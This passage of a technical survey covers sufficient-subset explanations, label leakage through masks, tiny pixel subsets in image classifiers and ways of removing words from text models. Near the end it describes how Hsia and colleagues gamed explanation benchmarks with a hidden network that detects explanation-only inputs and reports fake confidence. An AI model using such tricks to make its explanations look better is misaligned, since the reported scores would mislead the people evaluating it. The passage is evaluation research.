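| 1, 1 | first feature = 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | second feature = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | second feature = 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | nothing | 0 | 0.25 |

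Anyone who knows the rule can always name the label from an average of 0.75 features, even though computing the sum requires both. The rule breaks the condition because it keeps the first feature for the input (1, 1) but drops it for (1, 0), where it has the same value.

By this definition, removing the object in the left-or-right task leaks nothing. An empty left half already implies that the object was on the right, so the choice of mask adds no information to the kept values. Rong and colleagues count this information about the object's side as leakage. The two definitions differ in whether they attribute to the kept values what those values imply about the rest of the image.

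To test existing methods, Oosterhuis and colleagues built a small problem with ten binary features and the label (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₉x₁₀)². Because they knew the probability of every input, they could calculate the lowest error that a selector without leakage can achieve for a given average number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all beat this limit. TabNet, a network with built-in feature selection, made perfect predictions from only two features.

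Ellinson and colleagues, by contrast, list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage. Their experiments test whether explanations omit switching features, and REAL-X always kept those features. Both findings can be correct, because REAL-X's predictor has learned no code, but its selector still receives the whole input and can show the values that point to the right label while hiding the others.

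The strict condition rules out most searches for sufficient subsets as well. The earlier classifier labels a review "positive" if it contains "superb" or both "not" and "bad". The smallest explanation is {not, bad} only when "superb" is absent, so choosing that subset reveals the absence of a word outside it. This does no harm with a frozen classifier, because both explanations are correct and the classifier cannot adapt to how the search chooses. The leak matters when a trained predictor, or a reader who knows the method, can use it.

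Sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), the method that Oosterhuis and colleagues propose, satisfies the condition by never looking ahead:

1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Decide whether to stop, using only the visible features.
3. Otherwise choose more features to reveal, again using only the visible ones, and go back to step 2.

Once revealed, a feature stays visible, so a value outside the final subset cannot have influenced any decision. However, the selector takes its first step without seeing any values, so that step follows the same probabilities for every input. If all combinations of values are possible, a selector that may keep only one feature cannot adapt to the input.

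On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, SUWR with six patches of 3 by 3 pixels was more accurate than a method that keeps the same ten patches for every image. It recognised one pair of trousers from two patches. Its explanation size differs from the usual one because it counts every patch the method looked at, including any that turned out to be useless. SUWR also trains its own predictor rather than explaining an existing classifier, and revealing a large photograph in small steps takes a lot of computation.

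Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues, keeps joint training but makes removed features hard to recognise. The predictor receives

z = m·x + (1 − m)·x̂,

where each mask value m lies between 0 and 1 and x̂ is a random draw from the values that the feature takes in the data. A constant such as zero can serve as a signal, while a random value looks like any other. In the typical run, Hide&Seek kept the switching feature for every input, compared with about 51% of inputs for INVASE and 58% for L2X. The rate stayed above 99% even when the features were strongly correlated.

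A selector that receives the whole input can leak the label even if the mask values are all 0 or 1 and the random draws are conditioned on the kept features. Ellinson and colleagues state that these two conditions make leakage impossible, and their practical version meets neither. Suppose the label equals the first feature, and 100 other features are fair coin tosses. The selector keeps the coins that match the label, and fresh tosses replace the rest. The predictor then receives about 75 ones when the label is 1 and about 25 when it is 0, so it can learn the label from coins that are unrelated to it. The size penalty discourages this, since keeping only the first feature gives a much smaller explanation, but the random fill does not prevent it.

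Partial masks also make the count of selected features less precise. Hide&Seek counts a feature as selected when m exceeds 0.5, so a feature with m = 0.4 counts as removed even though 40% of its original value still reaches the predictor.

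## Are the tiny sufficient subsets of image classifiers real?

In a study of what they call overinterpretation, Carter and colleagues found that standard image networks still give the same answers with almost full confidence when more than 90% of the pixels are removed. To people, the remaining pixels look like meaningless specks. The search tests each subset on the network itself, so the network does give these answers. It is less clear whether the pixels contain evidence about the class or are just inputs that this particular network happens to respond to.

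### How Carter and colleagues measured the subsets

For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 32 by 32 pixel images, the study used three convolutional networks: ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16. It searched for subsets with the original SIS procedure at a threshold of 0.99, and replaced removed pixels with the average value, which is zero after normalisation. The mean subset covered 2.36% of the image for ResNet20, 2.53% for ResNet18 and 2.18% for VGG16, or 22 to 26 pixels.

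For ImageNet photographs, Carter and colleagues used an Inception v3 network and the faster Batched Gradient SIS, masking 100 pixels at a time, with a threshold of 0.9. The mean subset covered 9.14% of the photograph, or about 8,200 of its 89,401 pixels. The class averages ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin", a tall fur hat, to 40.0% for "English foxhound". Some of this variation may come from the fill used for masked pixels.

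Many of the pixels that the search kept in ImageNet photographs lay near the edges. In a photograph of a pizza, it kept parts of the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, it kept sky. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

However, the location of the pixels also depends on the search. On CIFAR-10, ResNet20's pixels clustered along the bottom edge, which the researchers traced to how the program chose between pixels whose removal gave equal scores. When they broke the ties with a tiny amount of random noise, the pixels moved towards the centre. Batched Gradient SIS also favoured the edges of CIFAR-10 images more than the original search did. Carter and colleagues reply that every subset is sufficient, whichever search finds it. That is correct, but it means the border pixels can't show which parts of a complete photograph the network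 uses.

### What makes the subsets larger

Four people tried to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images from the pixels the search ranked highest. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. Guessing would give 10%, and people recognise about 94% of complete images. Carter and colleagues infer that larger subsets are more meaningful, and treat growth in subset size as a sign that a network overinterprets less. People do recognise more when they see more of a picture, but the inference is doubtful because a network's subset could also grow by including more meaningless pixels.

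The subsets may be small because neural networks are overconfident. To test this, the researchers calibrated each network by dividing its class scores by a temperature, then repeated the search with the same threshold.

| Network | Mean size before | Mean size after | Images reaching 0.99 before | Images reaching 0.99 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 2.36% | 2.94% | 7,829 | 5,805 |
| ResNet18 | 2.53% | 3.54% | 8,596 | 5,934 |
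| VGG16 | 2.18% | 8.26% | 9,048 | 23 |

Fewer images reached the threshold after calibration, but the two ResNets still needed less than 4% of the image, so overconfidence alone does not explain their small subsets. The VGG16 figure is weak evidence because it is based on only 23 images.

The subsets also grew when Carter and colleagues averaged the class scores of 5 or 15 networks. They suggest that the combined model needs several independent signals at once. But the subsets would also grow if each network had its own quirks, because pixels that exploit one network's quirk would not produce high class scores in the others.

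Input dropout had a similar effect. The researchers set a random fifth of the pixels to zero in training and testing. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by one to three points, while accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with noise, blur and other damage, rose by five to six. They think dropout disrupts misleading signals in the images. The larger subsets fit that explanation, but they would also fit if training with zeros had stopped the networks from reacting to zero-filled pixels in ways a search could exploit.

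The study also found that misclassified images had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images. Kelly and colleagues later found the opposite on ImageNet, where all 15 of their networks needed more pixels for wrong answers. The average difference was 2.6% of the image after they adjusted for differences in accuracy. Kelly and colleagues used a class test, whereas Carter and colleagues required a fixed confidence and left out images that did not reach it. Subset size therefore does not reliably indicate error across studies.

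### The defence from retraining

The main defence of the tiny subsets is an experiment with new networks. Carter and colleagues kept the 5% of pixels that backward selection removed last from each CIFAR-10 image and set the others to zero. They then trained networks from scratch on these masked images and tested them on test images masked in the same way. As in ROAR, high accuracy would mean that the masked images still carry information about the class. The table also includes results from the supplement, where they trained one architecture on pixels selected using another.

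| Pixels kept | Frozen source network | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |
| 5% chosen by a ResNet20 | 92.48% | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| 5% chosen by a ResNet18 | 94.76% | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| 5% chosen by a VGG16 | 93.27% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |
| 5% at random | – | 50.25% | 51.27% | 53.66% |

The new networks did almost as well with 51 pixels as ordinary networks do with 1,024, and far better than with 51 random pixels. Giving the new network a different architecture from the one used to choose the pixels made little difference. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets are valid statistical signals in the dataset, which any network could learn.

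### Accuracy follows the network that chose the pixels

The results in the same table could also mean that the choice of pixels reveals the source network's prediction. The search chooses 51 pixels from a test image only after the source network has classified the complete image, and it keeps pixels that support the predicted class. If a new network can infer the prediction from this choice, it will be nearly as accurate as the source network without having to recognise the object.

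Carter and colleagues used the predicted class instead of the true one so that the selection would not reveal the right answer for misclassified images. This works, but the source network's prediction is right for well over 90% of the images, so passing it on is enough to produce the high accuracy.

The scores fit this reading closely. A ResNet20 normally scores 92.52%, but it scores 94.88% with pixels selected by a ResNet18. A ResNet18 drops from 95.17% to 92.53% with pixels selected by a ResNet20. Both results are close to the normal score of the network that selected the pixels. Networks given pixels selected by VGG16 score slightly below VGG16 itself.

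The pattern also holds for damaged images. A ResNet20 trained on complete images classifies 69.44% of CIFAR-10-C correctly. A ResNet20 trained on ResNet18's pixels reaches 75.14%, close to the 75.08% that ResNet18 networks reach on the complete damaged images. The improvement probably arises because the selected pixels reveal the larger network's classification, since removing 95% of a damaged image is unlikely in itself to help a small network recognise what it shows.

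The variation between training runs suggests the same thing. Five ResNet20 networks trained on complete images had accuracies on CIFAR-10-C with a standard deviation of 0.52 points, compared with 0.03 points for five trained on the pixels that a ResNet20 had chosen. This would be expected if the second five all repeated the answers of the network that chose the pixels, although similar accuracy does not prove that they made the same mistakes.

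The selection of pixels could reveal the class in two ways. The first is through the positions of the kept pixels, which the constant fill does not hide. The choice of 51 pixels out of 1,024 can encode about 288 bits, far more than a class label needs. Rong and colleagues found that masks alone can reveal a great deal about the class on CIFAR-10, but their masks came from gradient-based attribution methods, not from SIS.

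The second is through the pixel values. A search for "ship" could keep the few blue pixels in a picture of a frog on a leaf. Their values would be unchanged, but because of the selection, a new network would learn that blue pixels mean "ship".

One result counts against the idea that the exact positions of the kept pixels encode the class. Carter and colleagues repeated the training with random crops and mirror images, which shift and flip the pattern of kept pixels. Accuracy on the subsets barely fell, to 92.26% for ResNet20 and 94.51% for ResNet18. If positions do encode the class, the code must survive these changes, for example by using the rough arrangement of the pixels.

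The pixels may be meaningful even if the rival reading is correct. If a ResNet18 mistakes a frog for a cat, the search may keep the most cat-like parts of the picture, and these could mislead any other network too. A source network that picks out real evidence for its answers would therefore produce the same pattern of scores. But the 95% accuracy still can't show how much those pixels reveal about the class, because it also reflects the source network's processing of the complete image. The comparison with random pixels has the same flaw, since random selection doesn't pass on any network's answer.

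Several experiments could help to separate these explanations:

- A network could learn from the SIS masks alone, without pixel values.
- The search could look for pixels that support a randomly assigned class. If new networks then named the assigned class, the selection would be supplying the answer.
- Researchers could check whether the new networks repeat the source's mistakes.
- The whole measurement could use fills that hide the mask.

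No one seems to have published any of these experiments for the SIS subsets.

### Tests on complete images and on other networks

Carter and colleagues also took the networks trained on 5% subsets and tested them on complete images. If a network had learned what frogs and ships look like, some of that knowledge should carry over. If it had learned to infer the class from which pixels were kept, it should do badly, because a complete image keeps them all.

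| Network | Trained on selected pixels | Trained on random pixels | Selected pixels, with crops and flips | Random pixels, with crops and flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 21.02% | 38.66% | 10.87% | 37.08% |
| ResNet18 | 20.86% | 26.05% | 11.83% | 20.98% |
| VGG16 | 41.63% | 25.73% | 14.32% | 27.58% |

Without crops and flips, ResNet20 did much worse after training on selected pixels, VGG16 did much better, and the gap for ResNet18 was smaller than the variation between runs. With crops and flips, all three networks did worse after training on selected pixels, and the two ResNets did about as well as guessing.

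This is only weak evidence for the rival reading. Carter and colleagues point out that complete images are far out of distribution for networks trained on 5% of the pixels, and that these networks may rely on different features. Randomly chosen pixels also spread evenly over the image and preserve its rough layout, which may prepare a network better for complete images.

In another test, Carter and colleagues took the subsets of one ResNet18 and showed them, without further training, to other networks trained on complete images. The original network classified 94.8% of the subsets correctly, compared with 25.8% for a second ResNet18 with a different random start, 27.5% for a VGG16 and 29.2% for a ResNet20. They conclude that the dataset contains many different patterns and that each network relies on its own. Another explanation is that the original network's answers on the subsets depend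 on accidents of its training run, as Hase and colleagues would predict for inputs unlike the training data.

However, the poor transfer doesn't prove that the pixels are uninformative, because a frozen network can miss information that is present. Frozen networks score only about 10% on random 5% subsets, but new networks can learn to classify half of those subsets correctly. Also, 25.8% is well above guessing, so the networks share some of what they respond to.

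On ImageNet, the evidence that the selected pixels contain real information is stronger, but selecting them improves accuracy less. Newly trained Inception v3 networks reached 71.37% accuracy on the tenth of the pixels that the search selected and 64.53% on a random tenth, compared with 77.21% for the original network on complete photographs. A random tenth of the pixels is therefore enough for most of the accuracy.

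The ImageNet results also include top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five most likely classes. The random tenth did better on this measure, with 85.36% against 83.73% for the selected pixels. When the first answer was wrong, the true class was among the next four in 59% of cases with random pixels and 43% with selected ones. This makes sense if selection keeps the evidence for the source's answer and discards the evidence for its rivals. ResNet50 shows a similar pattern, although its selected pixels remained slightly ahead on top-five accuracy.

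### Recent measurements across architectures

More recent studies using a different search and larger networks have also found small subsets. The table shows the 15 zero-fill measurements by Kelly and colleagues, grouped by family.

| Family | Mean subset size | Accuracy on 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
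| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

The two families with the smallest subsets were among the most accurate, so a small subset does not by itself indicate a poor classifier. The families differ in size, input resolution and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. As with the CIFAR-10 networks, different models relied on different pixels. The average Dice overlap between the best models of each family was only 0.14 to 0.30.

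Kelly and Chockler compared a ResNet50, a MobileNet and a Swin transformer, again using ReX and a zero fill. MobileNet needed the most pixels to keep its original classification. But the comparison depends on how the search ranks pixels. With a Grad-CAM ranking, the average subset had about 2,560 pixels for ResNet50 and 30,460 for Swin, or roughly 5% and 61% of a standard-size input image.

Kelly and Chockler also tested what the network predicts after the explanation is removed. They used larger subsets, whose removal must change the class. After they removed such a subset from a photograph of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 classified it as a guenon, another monkey. In another example, the class changed from washbasin to toilet seat. The pixels removed in these examples seem to hold the details that separate similar classes, which is better evidence of meaningful content than sufficiency alone.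 But it doesn't directly show that the much smaller subsets, which are only sufficient, have meaningful content too.

Some tiny subsets look meaningful. For one photograph of an otter, *EXP-CAM* (2025) reports an explanation of about 2% of the pixels, mostly on the face and fur, that keeps the label with high confidence. This shows that a tiny subset need not consist of background specks, though a single example can't establish how common such subsets are.

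Chanchal and colleagues provide the most useful check on the role of the fill. Their method, ConvAD, sends the mask through a convolutional network along with the image and, at set points, switches off every internal cell that has received only masked input. Cells at the border still mix masked and visible pixels, so some information leaks through. The table compares ConvAD with a zero fill and with layer masking, using ReX on ImageNet. The first figure in each entry is for subsets that keep 90% of the original confidence, and the second is for subsets that keep only the class.

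| Removal method | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-V2 | RegNetY-12GF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero fill | 10.97% / 2.91% | 17.40% / 9.31% | 6.29% / 1.83% |
| Layer masking | 7.66% / 5.29% | 19.21% / 11.91% | 15.11% / 6.77% |
| ConvAD | 23.78% / 7.11% | 26.70% / 16.26% | 15.92% / 7.69% |

Under the class test, ConvAD's subsets were between 1.7 and 4.2 times as large as those found with zeros. All were below 17% of the image, so the networks can predict the same class from a small part of the image even without a pixel fill. The smallest figures, such as 1.83% for RegNetY, depend on replacing the removed pixels with zeros.

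ConvAD does not give the true size either. Layer masking also avoids filling removed pixels with a fixed value, but for ResNet-50 at the 90% threshold, the subsets found with ConvAD were three times as large as those found with layer masking. Chanchal and colleagues add that layer masking, unlike ConvAD, can change a network's prediction even when nothing is masked.

The researchers argue for ConvAD partly because its subsets keep their class more often on new backgrounds and in other networks. Larger subsets have an advantage in such tests, as the researchers note about a simplified version of layer masking. When they pasted ConvAD's subsets into photographs of other classes, only about 20% kept their class, even at the 90% threshold. This test is hard because the new photograph contains strong evidence for its own class.

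## Removing words from text

Deleting a word changes the sentence around it, so researchers have tried several other ways to make a word disappear.

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and records the token's position. The table shows what happens when "great" is removed from the review "The movie is great. I really liked it."

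| Method | What the model receives | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The movie is. I really liked it." | Later words move up one position, and the first sentence is broken |
| Mask token | The review with a special "hidden word" token in the gap | Ordinary training for the task never uses this token |
| Padding token | The review with a filler token in the gap | Filler normally comes after the end of a short text |
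| Zero embedding | The review with a list of zeros in the gap | No real word has this embedding |
| Blocked attention | The full review, but no other word can draw information from "great" | The model combines fewer words than usual |
| Random word | "The movie is Tuesday. I really liked it." | The new word may be nonsense or evidence for another class |
| Language model | "The movie is good. I really liked it." | The new word may restore the evidence |

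In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) prefer replacing words with the mask token to deleting them, because the length of a text can itself help a classifier.

Replacing characters can also change how the model splits the text into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) reports an extreme case from a DNA model. Intact sequences of 512 letters averaged 111.5 tokens. After 300 letters in each were replaced with "N", the code for an unknown base, the same sequences averaged 445.9 tokens, four times as many.

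Blocked attention avoids both problems, and *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses it for that reason. Blocking a token sets its attention weight to zero, and the standard procedure then rescales the other weights so that they still add up to 1. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is blocked, the other two weights become 0.6 and 0.4.

The block has to apply at every position. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets out the calculation for the token the model is about to generate. If only that token were blocked from attending to "great", the words after "great" could still pass on information from it.

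### Averaging over likely words

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, apply the average over plausible completions, described earlier for images, to single words. Let x₋ᵢ be the text without word i. The probability of class y is then

p(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ_v p(v | x₋ᵢ) · p(y | x₋ᵢ, v),

where v runs over the vocabulary. The first factor is the probability that the language model BERT gives to v in the gap, and the second is the classifier's probability of y once v is there. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a probability below 0.00001 and rescale the rest.

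Suppose that BERT fills the gap in the film review with "great" (probability 0.6), "good" (0.3) or "terrible" (0.1), and that the classifier's probabilities of "positive" are then 0.99, 0.97 and 0.60. The weighted average is 0.945, so removing "great" makes little difference. This is partly because "I really liked it" makes BERT more likely to fill the gap with praise. A small subset that keeps "liked" would have the same effect on BERT's replacements, which would raise the average probability of "positive".

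One real review was "It's also, clearly, great fun." Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890, although a comma carries no sentiment. Replacing it with "a" lowered the probability only to 0.977. Across 500 explanations, words that people had labelled neutral received an average importance of 0.175 with the padding token and 0.053 with the new method. A search that used the padding token would probably have to restore some of these neutral words, which would enlarge the subset.

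Kim and colleagues also ran a deletion test, and their method did best, with an area of 0.497 against 0.528 for the padding token. But the test replaced words with BERT's suggestions, which is the same kind of fill their method uses. They stopped after replacing 20% of the words because BERT's suggestions get worse when too many words are missing. Most searches for sufficient subsets remove far more. The exact sum also becomes impossible to compute, since 20 gaps with ten candidates each have 10²⁰ combinations.

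### Which replacement disturbs a classifier least?

Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods on film reviews and on SNLI's sentence pairs. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how far accuracy fell. Every method removed the same tokens, so any difference came from the method. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, ten times each on both datasets.

Using the mask token and blocking attention worked best. On film reviews, replacing words with zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with the mask token, and deleting words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention to them. Kim and colleagues had left the mask token out of their comparison because it never appears while classifiers are being trained on their task. The token was part of BERT's earlier, general training,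 which may be why BERT handles it so well.

Averaging over a language model's suggestions was regularly more than ten accuracy points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a sign of how familiar the input is to the classifier, but I would not trust it as one for this method.

When most of a positive review is missing, BERT may complete it as a fluent negative one, which the classifier would correctly call negative. Whatever the cause, a search that fills gaps with BERT would often have to restore more words.

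### Questions reduced to a single word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used deletion to find out how little text a model needs. Their method, input reduction, works as follows:

1. Use the gradient to estimate how much the probability of the model's answer would fall without each word.
2. Delete the word with the smallest estimated fall.
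3. Repeat for as long as the answer stays the same.

To find even shorter texts, they followed up to five candidate deletions at a time.

"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" removes words from questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), questions about a photograph (VQA) and the second sentence of each SNLI pair. On average, 2.27 words were left in SQuAD, 2.30 in VQA and 1.50 in SNLI, and the models were about as confident as before. For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model gave the same correct answer when only the word "did" was left, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

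People did much worse on most of the shortened texts. The last column of the table shows their results after the models received the extra training described below.

| Task | Full text | Shortened text | Shortened text after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
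| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

The SQuAD figures measure overlap with the correct answer, and the others are percentages of correct answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident on inputs that make no sense.

However, the word counts leave out much of the evidence, because the model still had the whole paragraph, photograph or first sentence. If a paragraph about Tesla's spending contains one obvious answer, the model may choose it whatever the question is. "Did" is then a sufficient subset of the question, but the sufficient subset of the complete input also includes part of the paragraph.

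Some of the remaining words may also be real clues. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened SNLI examples to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. The second sentences in SNLI are known to contain patterns that reveal the answer without the first sentence. A word can therefore help any model trained on this dataset predict the answer without helping a person do so. Carter and colleagues' tiny image subsets transferred much less well to other frozen networks.

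The extra training taught the models to be uncertain about the shortened texts. It raised the average length of the subsets to 4.97 words for SQuAD, 2.20 for SNLI and 2.87 for VQA, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. Feng and colleagues report that people improved on all three tasks, although their table shows a small drop for one of the SNLI classes. Training on randomly shortened texts of the same length did not lengthen the subsets.

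### Training on incomplete text

Hase and colleagues also trained classifiers on incomplete texts, but with the correct label as the target. They added a masked copy of every training text, which kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. (They did not train with the language model's suggestions, which would have taken too much computation.)

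They then searched for the best subsets of a fixed size and measured how much confidence the classifier lost when it received only those words. The table gives this loss in percentage points, averaged over subsets of 5% to 50% of the text, with blocked attention as the removal method. A negative number means the classifier was more confident with the subset than with the full text. Random search tries random subsets and keeps the best, while local search improves subsets through small changes.

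| Dataset | Random search, ordinary training | Random search, masked training | Local search, ordinary training | Local search, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.54 | 15.38 | −1.65 | 14.16 |
| BoolQ | −0.58 | −2.51 | −1.17 | −3.52 |
| Evidence Inference | −17.05 | −12.69 | −20.76 | −20.33 |
| FEVER | −1.51 | −1.24 | −2.04 | −3.66 |
| MultiRC | −7.42 | −5.97 | −10.17 | −9.77 |

On SNLI, the ordinary classifier seemed to need only a few words, but the classifier trained on masked texts lost about 15 points of confidence on its best subsets. A search with a high confidence threshold would probably return larger subsets for the second classifier. Hase and colleagues suggest that it is easier to find words that push confidence to an extreme when masked texts are unfamiliar to the model.

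The effect was much smaller on the other four datasets. In those, the searches never removed the question or claim that accompanies each document, so the classifier always had some intact text. SNLI's sentences are also short, and 5% of a pair is only a word or two.

The search method also mattered. With ordinary training on SNLI, the words chosen by LIME lost 20.00 points, while those chosen by local search gained 1.65. That difference is larger than the effect of masked training.

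For a model that predicts the next word, training on incomplete texts had the opposite effect on explanation size. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest set of context words from which GPT-2 would still predict the same next word. Their search starts with only the last word of the context, then repeatedly adds the word that most increases the probability of the prediction, until the prediction ranks first. The words keep their original positions, and nothing fills the gaps between them.

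The test used short passages, such as one that mentions Japan, digresses, and ends with a prompt for the capital. The original GPT-2 needed 13.1 tokens on average, compared with 7.1 after training on incomplete contexts. In 40 cases where an exhaustive search was possible, the subsets were on average 1.2 times as long as the true minimum.

The untrained model's subsets were larger because of its mistakes. When it received only the word "the", anywhere except at the start, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". The search had to add words until such mistakes no longer changed the prediction. A classifier that handles partial text badly will often still give the original answer by chance on SNLI, which has only three classes. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so a mistaken prediction almost always differs from the original.

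Masking tokens by coin toss would have prepared GPT-2 poorly for short contexts, just as it prepares EVAL-X poorly for small subsets. Vafa and colleagues therefore drew the number of tokens to keep at random before choosing which ones, and half of the time they kept the complete context. The model's predictions on complete texts did not get worse.

On 107 story passages whose last word is hard to guess, the trained model needed 17.9 tokens, while the next best method, which ranked words by attention, needed 48.7. People guessed the word after seeing 6.0 words on average, but someone who knew the answer had chosen those words. Vafa and colleagues count parts of words for GPT-2 and whole words for people, so the two lengths are not strictly comparable.

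### Testing explanations with and without retraining

Remove and Retrain (ROAR) has the same weakness with redundant features in text. If an explanation correctly identifies "great" as important and ROAR masks it, the retrained model can still use "liked" to classify the film review as positive.

Madsen and colleagues solve this by recomputing the explanation after every round. Once "great" is masked, the retrained model has to rely on "liked". A good explanation method shows this, so the next round masks "liked" too. The repetition step in SIS has a similar purpose. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data with 16 features, the recursive test matched the ideal order of removal.

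Madsen and colleagues tested four explanation methods on eight datasets and two kinds of model, and no method was consistently best. Because they masked 10% of the tokens per round, two redundant words could still be removed in the wrong order within a round. The procedure also required new training every round.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoided retraining in a later paper, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, by fine-tuning RoBERTa once. In each batch, half of the texts were complete and the other half had a random share of their tokens masked, from none to all. The researchers then used the same model to make predictions and to test explanations. Training took roughly twice as long, but performance on complete texts did not drop on any of the 16 datasets.

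A statistical test checked whether masked texts were still unfamiliar to the model by comparing the model's internal activity on texts masked according to an explanation with its activity on randomly masked validation texts. The test often detected a difference after ordinary fine-tuning, but in most cases found none after masked fine-tuning. Finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none, but few other studies of masking check at all.

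A search can hide one side of the evidence even when the inputs are familiar to the model. On film reviews, the best search first removed the words that supported the right answer. This left the model with evidence for the wrong answer, so it did worse than it did with every word masked.

The study tested the order in which words should be removed but did not report the sizes of sufficient subsets. Its model is trained at every masking rate, so it would be a good candidate for measuring those sizes.

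### Raising the score without changing the explanation

A model's behaviour on complete texts does not constrain its behaviour on fragments. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* by adding a second network to an existing classifier. The second network detects whether the input is a complete text, only the words of an explanation, or the text without those words. Complete texts go to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations stay the same. The combined system reports a confidence of 1 in the explained class when given only the words of an explanation, and 0 when given the text without them.

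Sufficiency here is the confidence on the explanation minus the confidence on the full text, so a higher score is better. Each explanation contained the top-ranked 10% of the tokens.

| Explanation | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.08 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| LIME | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
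| Random words | −0.06 | 0.12 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The gains on film reviews were small because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident on the explanations. The score for removing the explanation rose much more, by 0.59 on average. With the added network, even random words scored better on the two measures combined than any genuine method did without it.

The same trick would make almost any tenth of a text pass a confidence threshold. This does not mean that published sizes are wrong, because an ordinary developer has no reason to build such a system. But two classifiers that agree on every complete text can have sufficient subsets of very different sizes, and someone who wants a model to look simple could exploit this. Hsia and colleagues also obtained top scores from EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random masks, by encoding the answer in which words they selected.

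### Minimal prompts and contexts for generative models

Most current language models generate text one token at a time and are trained without a token that means "nothing here". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that zero embeddings and padding are therefore unfamiliar inputs for them. The model in that paper is an exception because it learned to generate text by filling in masked tokens.

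Researchers remove words from text in several ways. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces words in questions with padding tokens, and *FrugalPrompt* (2025) deletes the words that an attribution method ranks lowest. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) filters words by part of speech, at five levels of strictness. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) asks a language model to rewrite the prompt more briefly. A rewritten prompt can contain words that were not in the original, so its length is not the size of a sufficient subset.

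*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* by Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) contains the closest equivalent to a sufficient subset. They started with a prompt containing worked examples of how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They deleted parts of the examples by delta debugging, the method that DD-CAM uses for units inside image networks. They counted a deletion as harmless if the model still produced the same formulas for two test inquiries, and did so again when they repeated the test.

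On average, 34.7% of the characters remained. The share was 12.7% in one run of Llama-3.3-70B and 61.6% for Mistral-Small-24B. It was generally lower for larger models, but with six models and one set of examples, the study cannot separate the effect of size from that of other differences. The measurements were also unstable. For Qwen-2.5-32B, 29.6% of the characters remained when its output was as predictable as possible and 44.3% when it was more random, but randomness had no consistent effect across models.

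The shortest prompts worked worst in other models. Llama-3.3-70B's prompt of about 29 tokens averaged about 49% accuracy there. Qwen's prompt of about 63 tokens produced no valid output in any of the other five models, but its prompt of about 97 tokens reached 93.4%. Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that very short prompts rely on one particular model's priors.

Deleting words makes sense if the goal is a cheaper prompt, since the user will send the shortened text. It is less suitable for explaining the original prompt, because the model's response to the remaining fragments may be largely unrelated to how it processed the full version.

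*SkillReducer* (2026) uses delta debugging to shorten, clause by clause, the descriptions that an AI agent uses to choose its tools and skills. It describes the result as a set of clauses with no smaller sufficient subset. This holds only if adding a clause never makes a correct choice wrong, which the paper states as an assumption.

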